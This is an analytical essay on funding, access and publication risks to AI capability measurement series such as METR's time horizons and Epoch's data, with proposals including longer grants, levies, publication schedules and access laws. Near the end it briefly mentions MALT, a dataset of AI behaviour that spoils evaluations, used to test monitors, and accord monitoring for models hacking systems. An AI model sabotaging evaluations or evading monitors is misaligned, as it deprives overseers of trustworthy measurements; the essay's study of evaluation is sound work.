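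A company can get a favourable result from a well-run trial by choosing what to compare. It can test its drug against a low dose of a competitor's, or measure the outcome on which its drug does best. Stephan Heres and colleagues found in 2006 that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of sponsored trials comparing newer antipsychotic drugs. Trials of the same two drugs could reach opposite conclusions depending on which company had paid for them.

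AI developers have similar choices about how much computing a model may use, which competitors to include and which benchmarks to put in the announcement. The Cochrane evidence therefore applies best to the scores that developers publish about their own models, and fairly well to evaluations that they commission. It's a poor guide to METR's time horizons, because METR chooses the tasks and no developer pays for the work. The figure of 1.27 suggests that careful methods would not be enough to remove bias from AI evaluations, but it isn't an estimate of the size of that bias.

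Some evaluators still think payment is acceptable. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be fairly compensated, as in larger and older industries. The Gujarat results are compatible with that view, because auditors there were paid under both systems and became more truthful once the factories could no longer choose them.

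### Bias in what gets measured

An evaluator can get every result right and still give the public a distorted picture, because the choice of questions and models also shapes that picture. Donors and developers clearly influence that choice, often openly. Sentinel Bio paid Epoch to track biological AI models, and Coefficient paid it to track data centres. There's nothing wrong with either grant, but Epoch would probably have done less work on both topics without the money.

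METR exists to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems, so it has less reason to study fraud, job losses or the effects of chatbots on children. Those subjects may get less attention because the donors most interested in AI measurement care more about catastrophes. If donors influence METR, the evidence is more likely to be in its choice of subjects than in its time horizons.

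Redaction can also remove a whole topic from what the public sees. METR studied how fast Anthropic's research is moving and whether anything, such as a shortage of computing power, would soon slow it down. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. The public can therefore read a good deal about Anthropic's current pace but much less about whether it can keep that pace up.

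The coverage of companies is just as uneven. METR lists eight reviews, evaluations and security exercises from January to early November 2026 that each concern a single developer, six about Anthropic and two about OpenAI. The six METR employees at Anthropic are equal in number to about a quarter of METR's technical staff, so the imbalance may well grow.

Readers can check for this kind of bias using public information, by comparing a list of the important models released in a year with a list of those that METR or Epoch examined. But to detect bias in a result, someone has to repeat the test, which outsiders can do only for released models.

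The imbalance penalises developers that cooperate. Anthropic gave METR the material for most of the criticism described in this section, while a company that gave METR nothing would have no comparable reviews. Ranking developers by the number of problems outside evaluators found would probably put the most open ones at the bottom.

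## What is lost when funding or access ends, and can it be recovered?

A donor or developer that dislikes a measurement series can stop supporting it instead of trying to influence its findings. None of the six main maintainers has closed, but several other collections of AI results have ended since 2017. They give some idea of how much of a series survives when its owner gives it up.

### Series that have already ended

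In 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, began collecting AI test results. EFF wrote at the launch that there was no good single place to find them. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) gathered scores on image recognition, translation, chess, Atari games and much else, partly from older collections. Coefficient Giving, which then had a different name, supported the work.

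EFF hoped the project would grow into a "self-sustaining community effort" backed by several organisations, according to its *AI metrics* page on the code-sharing site GitHub. But EFF updated the collection only during 2017. It keeps the old page "for historical interest" and doesn't explain there why it stopped. Peter Eckersley left EFF in 2018, and the site Papers with Code began doing a similar job that year, so either may have contributed.

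According to Coursera, an online education company, Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor started Papers with Code, and Facebook, now Meta, bought it in December 2019. Contributors linked research papers to their code, and leaderboards showed who held the top score on each test. Meta closed the site on 24 July 2025, for reasons that are unclear. Some researchers found out when their bookmarks opened GitHub instead.

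The developer platform Hugging Face announced the next day that it would work with Meta on a replacement. Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026) reported that nine months later the old address led to Hugging Face's list of trending papers and the leaderboards were gone. Codesota, a website that hopes to succeed Papers with Code, has an interest in stressing the loss. A member of Hugging Face's open-source team has also begun to rebuild the service, using AI agents to extract results from papers and checking the results personally.

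In March 2025, Hugging Face closed its Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested openly available models, including ones made by hobbyists. A post on its site by burtenshaw called the leaderboard "completed, retired, dead" and recommended several others, so that the field could "share the load" instead of relying on one company. This suggests that the effort of testing everyone's models was part of the reason. One user replied that the alternatives covered only the big providers' models, and that the old leaderboard just needed new tests every few months. Updating the tests that often is a lot to ask of a free service, but the complaint about coverage was fair, since most of the recommended leaderboards each covered one kind of model or task.

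| Series | Who paid | Why it stopped | Notice to users | What survives | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EFF's project | EFF and Coefficient Giving | Not explained | None known | Data file and charts from 2017 | Papers with Code, in effect |
| Papers with Code | Meta, from 2019 | Unclear | Little or none | Last snapshot of the data | Hugging Face and Codesota, in part |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | Hugging Face | Probably the effort of testing so many models | Little or none | Archive of results | Several narrower leaderboards |

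The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, handled a closure better. It announced on its *Leaderboards* site that it would stop accepting submissions at the end of April 2025 but would keep showing past results.

As far as is known, none of these owners had run out of money. Meta could have paid for Papers with Code indefinitely. A rich parent organisation protects a series only as long as somebody there wants to keep it. The AI Index is in the same position at Stanford.

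The raw data survived fairly well. Codesota (2026) points users to the last public snapshot of Papers with Code, which includes papers, datasets and evaluation results. But nobody corrects the errors in an abandoned archive. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* reports that Hugging Face re-evaluated 3,751 models in February 2025, a month before it closed its leaderboard. The leaderboard's software had rejected some correct answers on a mathematics test because of their format. The correction raised the average score on that test by 4.66 percentage points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

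If Hugging Face had closed the leaderboard in January, the wrong scores would probably have been final. Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds 7,059 datasets, but its main results files date from mid-2024, so anyone who wants the corrected scores has to look elsewhere.

These closures were also easy to recover from, because the maintainers had worked from published papers or models that anyone could download. A maintainer that tests unreleased models would leave a successor much less to work with.

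### Which gaps can somebody fill later?

Whether a gap is permanent depends mostly on who still has the thing that the maintainer would have measured.

| What is missing | Can somebody fill the gap later? |
|---|---|
| Laws, investment, published research | Usually, if the records were complete and still exist |
| Tests of open-weight models | Yes, if somebody kept a copy and can run it |
| Tests of other released models | While the developer still offers them |
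| Tests of retired or never-released models | Only with the developer's help |
| A company's internal data | Only if the company recorded the data and agrees to share them |
| What a company's staff expected at the time | Only if somebody wrote it down |
| Finished results that officials or a developer withheld | Yes, if whoever withheld them relents |

Gaps in tracking are easiest to fill when the data come from public records. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included an estimate that Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure had risen from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A maintainer that had not tracked Anthropic for three years could have made the same comparison that week. However, the 2023 figure may well have become available only because Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and a company that stays private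 can withhold such figures. Public records can also disappear, as when the US Commerce Department deleted its announcement of CAISI's new testing agreements within a week.

Open-weight models are nearly as safe, because a developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. But METR still needs a provider that runs them correctly and doesn't keep METR's private tasks.

### How long a released model stays available

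Most of the leading American models run only on computers belonging to their developers or to partners such as Microsoft, and the developers regularly withdraw them. OpenAI calls a model "deprecated" once it has announced the retirement, but customers can keep using the model until its shutdown date. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, an earlier copy of it and, for OpenAI's two models, the consultancy Private DevOps. The last column counts from the date in the model's technical name, which is usually close to its release date.

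| Model | Notice given | Withdrawn | Length of notice | Age when withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 28 October 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 114 days | 12 months |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 19 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 62 days | 16 months |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 days | 25 months |
| OpenAI o3 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | 20 months |
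| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | 16 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | 15 months |

Sixty days is enough for a maintainer that is still working, since METR needs one to two weeks to measure a time horizon, but it doesn't help one that has dismissed its staff. A maintainer that had lost its funding in January 2025 and recovered it in March 2026 would have missed Claude Sonnet 3.7 completely, because Anthropic released and withdrew the model in between.

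Such a maintainer could still test the open-weight models from those 14 months. But the strongest of these are mostly Chinese and, by CAISI's estimates, months behind the leading American models. Filling in only those points would make progress during the gap look slower than it was.

The retirements also affect series that have run without a break, because maintainers need older models to link new tasks to old ones. Eckersley and Nasser noticed the same problem with the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest for chatbots whose questions changed every year. They suggested giving each year's questions to the best entrants from previous years, which works only if those entrants still exist.

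METR has this problem now. Kinniment and colleagues published results on longer tasks on 20 November 2026, three weeks before GPT-5 was due to become unavailable and two months before Claude Opus 4.5, which had led METR's chart in January, was due to follow. If METR has not already run both models on every new task it may want to use, it has little time left to do so as an ordinary customer. Anthropic recommends that users of Opus 4.5 move to Opus 5.5, which works for businesses but not for researchers measuring how far models have advanced since Opus 4.5.

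Researchers can sometimes get around a retirement date by using another platform. Microsoft's Azure service follows a separate calendar for OpenAI's models, and other platforms that offer Anthropic's models can have different dates too. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists "limitations on research" among the costs of retiring models, and the company has promised to preserve their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Researchers could therefore still test a retired Claude model, but only if Anthropic allowed it.

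Even if a model is still available, testing it later may not give the result the maintainer would have got at the time. A newer scaffold can make an old model perform better, so a maintainer that used 2028 software to fill an earlier gap would overstate what the model's first users could do with it. To avoid this, the maintainer would also need to have kept the old software and settings.

### Unreleased models and company records

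In May 2026 METR published a time horizon for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Developers usually replace early versions before general release, so if METR had not tested it in time, nobody could have made the measurement later with an ordinary account. Ordinary accounts also don't give access to the versions without safeguards that AISI and CAISI test.

Some company records would survive a missed visit. Anthropic, for example, presumably stores many of the files that METR used for its November assessment. If Anthropic agreed, an evaluator who arrived in 2028 could use those files to reconstruct part of what the missed visit would have found.

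The interviews would be much harder to reconstruct. METR asked staff, while they were doing the work, how much AI was helping them. Two years later some would have left, and the rest would know how things had turned out. Mowshowitz notes that METR also saw forecasts of a future model's results. A forecast is useful for judging a company's foresight only if somebody records it before the result is known.

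The evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's report is easier to recover, because it exists and METR has seen it. Details of training methods lose commercial value as competitors catch up, so Anthropic could release them in a few years with little commercial harm, though this would help historians more than a parliament that has to make decisions in 2026.

### The arithmetic of delay

A stale value is misleading because readers tend to treat the latest published figure as the current one. If a quantity doubles every d months and the last value is t months old, the present value is higher by this factor:

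2^(t/d)

If the doubling time is four months, a value that is three months old is too low by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. The table also shows METR's original doubling time of seven months and its recent one of about 3.6 months.

| Age of the last value | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
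| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 10 |

Delays of this kind happen even when funding and access continue. In August 2026 the newest value in METR's log was from 8 May, so anyone who treated it as current was probably wrong by a factor of about 1.7.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 shows how quickly a measurement can become outdated. On 14 January the leading model on METR's chart was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours, and she used that as her starting point. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At one doubling every four months, its horizon should have been a little under eight hours, but METR estimated about 12. Some of the difference may be noise, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain. By early March Cotra considered her forecasts for software "much too conservative".

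For short gaps, the delay matters less than the existing uncertainty. ErnestScribbler attributed a factor of 2.3 to possible errors in METR's human times. At a four-month doubling time, a value has to be almost five months old before the delay causes an error that large. Readers can also correct for the delay because they know the direction of the error, but they can't tell whether the human times are too long or too short.

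A factor of 1.7 also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes, so an out-of-date value in that range would have hidden very little. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling. Leading models are now well above 30 minutes, so a delay today probably hides more real progress than the same delay did when horizons were only a few minutes long.

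Multiplying an outdated figure by a growth factor to estimate its current value also assumes that growth has continued at the old rate. People pay for new measurements largely to check that assumption.

### What a later value does not restore

Suppose a series stands at 10 hours one January, publishes nothing for a year, and then reports 80 hours. The level is up to date again, and the average doubling time over the gap is four months. But very different histories fit those two values:

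| History | January | May | September | Next January | Value a year later if the latest pace continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 640 |
| Early jump, then nothing | 10 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Nothing, then a late surge | 10 | 10 | 10 | 80 | About 41,000 |

In the last row the horizon doubles three times in four months, so another year at that pace would bring nine more doublings, to 41,000 hours. That isn't a serious forecast. The example only shows that two values a year apart aren't enough to tell whether a field has stalled or is speeding up, and a government would want to respond very differently in each case.

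A maintainer can recover most of the path of progress by testing the models released during the gap, because each has a known release date. The tests have to be run before the models are retired. Nearly all of them should still be available after a gap of a few months, but Claude Sonnet 3.7 was available for only a year. Recovering the path also takes more testing than restoring the current level, since the maintainer has to test every important model it missed and not just the newest one.

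### When the best models are not public

The same calculation applies to a series that covers only public models, such as METR's November update. If a developer's best internal model is three months ahead of its best public one, and capabilities double every four months, the public series is too low by a factor of 1.7 on the day of publication. With a six-month lead, the factor is 2.8. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before release, so the lead in that case was at least about a month, which gives a minimum factor of about 1.2.

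This calculation is valid only if internal models follow the same trend as public ones but reach each point earlier. If their lead is also constant, data on public models show the correct growth rate, but with a delay.

If the lead is growing, the public series also understates the rate of progress. Suppose the lead grows from two months to five over a year in which public models improve eightfold. The public model at the start of the year was two months old when it was released, and the one at the end was five months old. Developers therefore made the eightfold gain in 12 + 2 − 5 = 9 months. Their internal models were doubling every three months, while the public ones doubled every four.

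Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much it matters to include internal models. According to Mowshowitz, adding recent ones raised the estimated speed-up in progress from about 1.7 times to about 1.9. That difference is well within METR's margin of error, but including the models undermined the interpretation of 2026 as a single jump.

Developers can also get more out of the same model than the public can. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does. Even if that figure is a loose guess, a customer's test can understate what a model does inside the company that made it.

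### Could other series make up for a loss?

Losing any one series would arguably be tolerable, because many organisations test AI models, developers publish their own figures, and statisticians can combine results from different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks (2025)* joins tests of different difficulty into a longer series than any single test would give, using a method like the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers describe their method as "extremely cheap".

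The history of discontinued series partly supports this view. Papers with Code replaced most of what EFF had been doing, and at least two groups are now trying to replace Papers with Code. Rankings that show roughly which public models are best have always been available.

But the method is cheap partly because other people have paid for the test results it uses. It also needs results from some models on both the old and new tests. If a test ends and its successor arrives after the older models are no longer available, nobody can tell how the two scales relate, and more rankings of current models would not help.

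Critics sometimes underrate developers' own figures. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's September report on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, six weeks before METR's estimate of about two. Someone who had read only Anthropic's publications would have known that progress was accelerating, but not how close the company already was in August to a doubling, which METR learned from the private version of a risk report.

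In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tests more directly whether one kind of figure can replace another. He used models' scores on Epoch's index to extend METR's chart, which gave horizons more than 30 times as high as those inside OpenAI and Google.

Naam found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extended chart predicted. Readers therefore can't convert one measure into the other by dividing by a constant ratio, and the two measures differ on the pace of progress as well as its level. Newsroom America reports that people disagree about what the gap means. Tidy tests may exaggerate progress, or employees may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the company's success rate.

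If METR closed, OpenAI's figures could not continue METR's series, because they are based on different tasks, which OpenAI's employees choose and outsiders can't repeat. Google's figures could not link the two series either, because Google's employees set different tasks. The only way to link such measures is to run the same models on both sets of tasks while the models and the people who know the tests are still available.

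## What would make the series last?

Most remedies that people have tried or proposed protect against only one kind of loss. CAISI had money and access when officials stopped its public reports, so a larger budget would not have saved the reports. A new right of access would not help a maintainer that can't pay its staff.

### Longer grants and more donors

Longer grants reduce the number of times a donor decides whether to renew. If each renewal has a 90% chance, a series on two-year grants needs four renewals to last ten years and has about a 66% chance of getting them all. With five-year grants it needs only one, so its chance rises to 90%. Even if the donor renewed only 70% of its five-year grants, the series would be slightly more likely to last ten years than it was on two-year grants.

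The British Treasury has done something similar for AISI by planning its budget to March 2030. The main objection is that five years is a long time in AI. METR's version 1.1 was running out of hard tasks within months, so a donor who had promised in early 2026 to pay for those tasks until 2031 would already regret it. A long grant should therefore pay to keep the series going and let the maintainer choose the tasks.

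Adding donors makes a total loss less likely, though it makes small losses more common. Suppose five donors each provide a fifth of a maintainer's income, and each has a 90% chance of renewing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaves is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

The chance that all five donors leave is one in 100,000, while a maintainer with a single donor has a 10% chance of losing all its income. The average loss is 10% of income in both cases. But a maintainer that loses a fifth of its income can skip some models or delay new tasks, and one that loses all of it has to close.

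Epoch AI would gain a lot from a second donor as large as Coefficient Giving, even though the donors' decisions would not be independent. A fall in AI shares could make several of them more cautious at once.

### Endowments

An endowment is a sum that an organisation invests and keeps, spending only part of the return. The Wikimedia Foundation began one for Wikipedia in 2016 and had raised $100 million by 2021. If a series costs C in its first year, its costs grow at a rate g and the investments return r, the endowment has to be:

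C / (r − g)

If investments return 6% a year and costs grow by 2%, a series that costs $3 million a year (an illustrative figure) needs an endowment of $75 million to run indefinitely. That is slightly more than all the commitments METR raised in six months of 2026. If costs grow by 5%, the series needs $300 million. If they grow as fast as the investments, no endowment is large enough. Tests for stronger models keep getting more expensive to make, so the pessimistic cases are quite plausible.

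A fund that the maintainer spends over ten years is more realistic. With the same 6% return and costs growing by 5% a year, it would need about $29 million to cover the series. Coefficient gave Epoch nearly that much in October.

Donors may object that money held in reserve does nothing during the next two years, which many of them consider the most important. That objection is reasonable, but it applies less to a fund for one series than to an endowment for a whole organisation. The fund's manager should avoid AI shares, which Epoch buys, because they could lose value in the same slump that makes donors stop giving, just when the series needs the reserve.

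### A levy on developers

Developers could easily afford all of this, but it is hard to take their money without letting them choose who measures them. Under a pooled levy, each developer would pay into a common fund by a fixed formula, and a third party would distribute the money. No developer could then punish a maintainer by cancelling its contract.

A compulsory fee on listed companies has helped fund American accounting standards for more than twenty years. The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the rules for company accounts, used to depend partly on voluntary contributions from the companies and accounting firms that had to follow them. After the Enron scandal, Congress replaced those contributions with the fee, which is based on a company's market value, in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. A similar fee pays for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects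 auditors.

The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, offers a gentler model. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have shared its core costs since 1980, but the institute chooses its own studies. In 2000 it published a reanalysis of a Harvard study that had linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry groups had attacked the study, but the reanalysis confirmed its main findings.

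AI companies have tried a small voluntary funding pool. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together with several philanthropists, announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million for outside research. A separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first. Meridian closed in 2025, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over the fund, so the people distributing the money are no longer separate from the companies.

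The levy could be small. Epoch estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a levy of 0.1% would raise nearly $40 million a year from Anthropic alone, more than twice the $15 million METR had told donors it could use in 2026.

The Gujarat experiment gives the idea some support, because pollution auditors reported more truthfully when a central fund paid them, although the researchers also assigned the auditors at random. The main objection is that whoever runs the fund would gain the power that donors have now, and politicians can attack a single fund more easily than a dozen foundations. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board that oversees company auditors, and the board survived only because the Senate changed the bill. METR would also have to decide whether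 its ban on developers' money covers a compulsory levy. It probably should not, because developers would have to pay the levy and so would not be doing METR a favour.

### The House bill for the US centre

On 25 June 2026, about two weeks after news broke that officials had halted CAISI's reports, the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law. The bill, H.R. 9363, is sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and would rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The centre exists because a president and a commerce secretary decided it should, and a later secretary could close it. If the bill became law, only Congress could formally abolish the centre.

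Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in all. Congress had provided up to $10 million for 2026. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and proposed $100 million a year, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, said the funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed.

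Even $20 million is only about a quarter of AISI's basic budget. It is also an authorisation, so Congress still has to vote to provide the money, usually every year. When Congress doesn't, even a long-established series can be left with a gap. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has had a legal mandate for generations, but it did not carry out its October household survey during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, so the American unemployment rate for that month is permanently missing.

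According to House Science Committee Republicans, the committee accepted an amendment by George Whitesides, a California Democrat, that would have the centre assess trends in autonomous AI research and development. METR studied much the same subject at Anthropic. If the centre repeated the assessment every year, it could produce the first official series on how far AI is speeding up its own progress.

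But people outside the government might not see it. The committee's summary of the amendment lists evaluating and assessing as the centre's tasks but does not mention publishing, and Roll Call's account of the bill does not describe any duty to publish either. Without such a duty, an official could halt the public reports again even after the bill became law.

After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. In November, ABC News described the centre's situation without mentioning a new law. If the current Congress does not pass the bill before it ends on 3 January 2027, Obernolte will have to reintroduce it.

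The committee also voted 29–0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The programme has run as a pilot since 2024 and gives academics computing power, data and tools. Obernolte argued that without it, only large companies might be able to do advanced AI research. It could help university evaluators cover the cost of testing open-weight models, though they would still have to ask developers for access to unreleased models.

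### A duty to publish on fixed dates

Official statisticians already have a good defence against quiet suppression. Under a long-standing directive from the White House budget office, US agencies announce the release dates of the main economic indicators before the year begins. If a minister or president held back a bad figure, everyone waiting for it would notice.

Congress could require something similar of CAISI, such as a comparison of the leading released models every March and September. The law could let the centre leave out details of attacks if it disclosed the omission. AISI could adopt a fixed schedule without a law, and its readers would then know whether its next trend report was late or cancelled.

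Security officials would object that they can't know in January whether a result will be safe to publish in September. That is true of some results, so the law would need an exception. But if the exception covered anything an official considered sensitive, the duty to publish would have little effect. A reasonable test is whether an outsider could have measured the same thing with an ordinary customer account. If so, the result should be published, because keeping it secret would protect almost nothing.

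Campaigners have asked for less than this. In September 2026, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the rules by which the government reviews advanced models under his June order. Publishing them would let outsiders see which models the government tests and for what, even if the scores stayed secret. However, it would also help developers stay just below the threshold.

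### Legal rights to test a model

The laws and proposals below all deal with outside scrutiny of AI models. Few of them let an outsider test anything.

| Law or proposal | Status | Which outsiders get access | Can they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable against developers since August 2026 | Experts appointed by the European Commission | Not by right |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Evaluators whom the developer accepts | Yes, though the developer can ask for a delay |
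| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None | – |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | None | – |
| Trump's June 2026 order | In force, but voluntary for developers | None; the access is for the government | – |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed in July 2026 | Independent auditors | Not clear |

The European Commission has the strongest power to demand access to models. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents don't give it enough information, or if it suspects a large-scale risk. It can demand access through an API (the connection programs use to reach a model) or other technical means, including the source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

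AISI had no power like the Commission's under Article 92 to demand a model when Anthropic declined to submit one in September. But the experts would work for the Commission and would have to keep the developer's secrets. METR could not use Article 92 to demand a model for its time-horizon chart. If the Commission used the power often but published little, Europe would end up like the United States today, where the public lacks the information the government has.

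The EU's code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the Act, is more useful to independent evaluators. Developers that sign it agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, as well as doing their own tests. After release, they also agree to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market
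- its raw reasoning text
- the version with the fewest safeguards.

The code also bars a developer from retaliating against evaluators who follow its disclosure policy, which normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days. These terms are much better than the ones METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI had to approve the text.

The exceptions are wide, however. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it can show that the new model is about as safe as an earlier one, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and not found one. The developer also sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, so an organisation can apply for access but can't insist on it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

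California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report with each new frontier model. They must state in the report how far outside evaluators were involved, but they can comply by writing that none were. An earlier draft also required yearly independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

Two smaller provisions in SB 53 are helpful. A developer that redacts a document it has to publish must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without giving the secret away, and must keep the full text for five years. The rule does not cover an evaluator's own report, such as METR's on Anthropic, but a similar rule for such reports would preserve the evidence until it was no longer commercially sensitive. Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic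 risks from models they use internally. These summaries are close to a series on unreleased models, although the public can't read them.

New York's RAISE Act resembles the Californian law. According to *In Defiance of Trump EO, NYS Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Regulating AI*, developers will have to report incidents of critical harm, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. That department already charges banks and insurers for the cost of supervising them, so New York could copy that arrangement if it ever wanted a levy. For now, the Act gives evaluators more information but no access to models for testing.

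Federal politicians have been more cautious about compulsion. Newsday (2026) reported that Trump postponed signing his June order by nearly two weeks over fears that a similar policy would weaken America's technological edge. Participation in the final version is voluntary. By the day he signed it, Obernolte and Trahan (2026) had a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes a title on the governance of frontier AI. The draft would put the US centre into law, but it would also override state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) explains in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Evaluators could lose some of the disclosures they get from California and New York unless Congress required equivalent ones.

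The same two politicians and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, went further in July with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that would vary with the size of the developer, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing assessments of catastrophic risk. The value of the audits to the public record would depend largely on who chose the auditors and whether they could publish their findings, because reports sent only to the company and a regulator would not maintain a public series.

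European law on social media comes closest to the right of access that AI evaluators lack. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, researchers can apply to a national regulator for data held by a very large online platform. The regulator checks that they are independent of commercial interests and can keep the data safe, then makes the request on their behalf. The researchers must publish their results free of charge. The platform can object that sharing the data would expose trade secrets or weaken its security, but the regulator decides.

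A similar rule for AI models would protect both access and publication, because the developer would no longer choose the evaluator. Developers would reply that a leaked model does far more damage than leaked posts, and METR's security incidents show the worry is reasonable. The regulator could start by requiring access to versions of released models without safeguards, under strict security, and later extend the right to unreleased models.

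### The White House accord

While Congress debated audits, the White House asked companies to commit to them voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list, although both develop AI models.

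The one-page text describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, looking for behaviour such as hacking into systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows for later laws or regulations, and Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

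It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the timetable:

| What each company has agreed to do | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that models are safe | December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan for technical safeguards, with dates | December 2026 |
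| Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards | January 2027 |
| Try to have a board committee meet and discuss compliance | January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire one on 31 December, agree a slow schedule and meet every deadline that does exist without an audit taking place. The last commitment is weaker still, because companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

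So each company reports on its compliance first to its own board. ABC News reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. The December dates make it easier for outsiders to notice if a company hires nobody, but they don't establish who checks the quality of the work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and is used to receiving reports that are never made public.

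The most important criticism, from Desai (2026) in *Schellman CEO*, is that the accord does not define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence means or what to do about conflicts of interest. A company could keep its promise by letting an experienced evaluator work with its internal tools for months, as Anthropic did with METR, or by hiring a firm that had helped design its controls to check a narrow list of them.

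Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments, and would benefit from strict rules on who may do them, but the criticism is right. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of commercial ties before the work starts, and reports that state what the assessor did not examine. The last of these matters most, because readers can easily mistake a clean report on three controls for a clean report on the company.

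Desai also points to a new service from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents. The service combines a standard audit of a company's security controls with technical tests that the assessors repeat every quarter. Quarterly tests by a stated method could start a series. But reports from that kind of security audit usually go to the company and its customers, so the series would be private unless the companies agreed to share it. The six signatories could do more for public measurement by agreeing to publish their auditors' main findings than by adding more internal controls.

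### Copies, code and private tasks

Maintainers can also prepare for their own failure, which is cheaper than preventing it. They can start by storing copies of their data with another organisation. Zenodo, an archive run by the physics laboratory CERN, hosts research data for free and gives each version a permanent identifier. If a maintainer deposited its results there after each update, the results would survive a bankruptcy or a change of website.

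Other researchers already use METR's public data. METR's progress report from late 2025 describes MALT, a dataset of AI behaviour that can spoil an evaluation. AISI used MALT to check how well different monitoring systems detect such behaviour. ErnestScribbler and Fithian were likewise able to test METR's trend because METR had published enough data.

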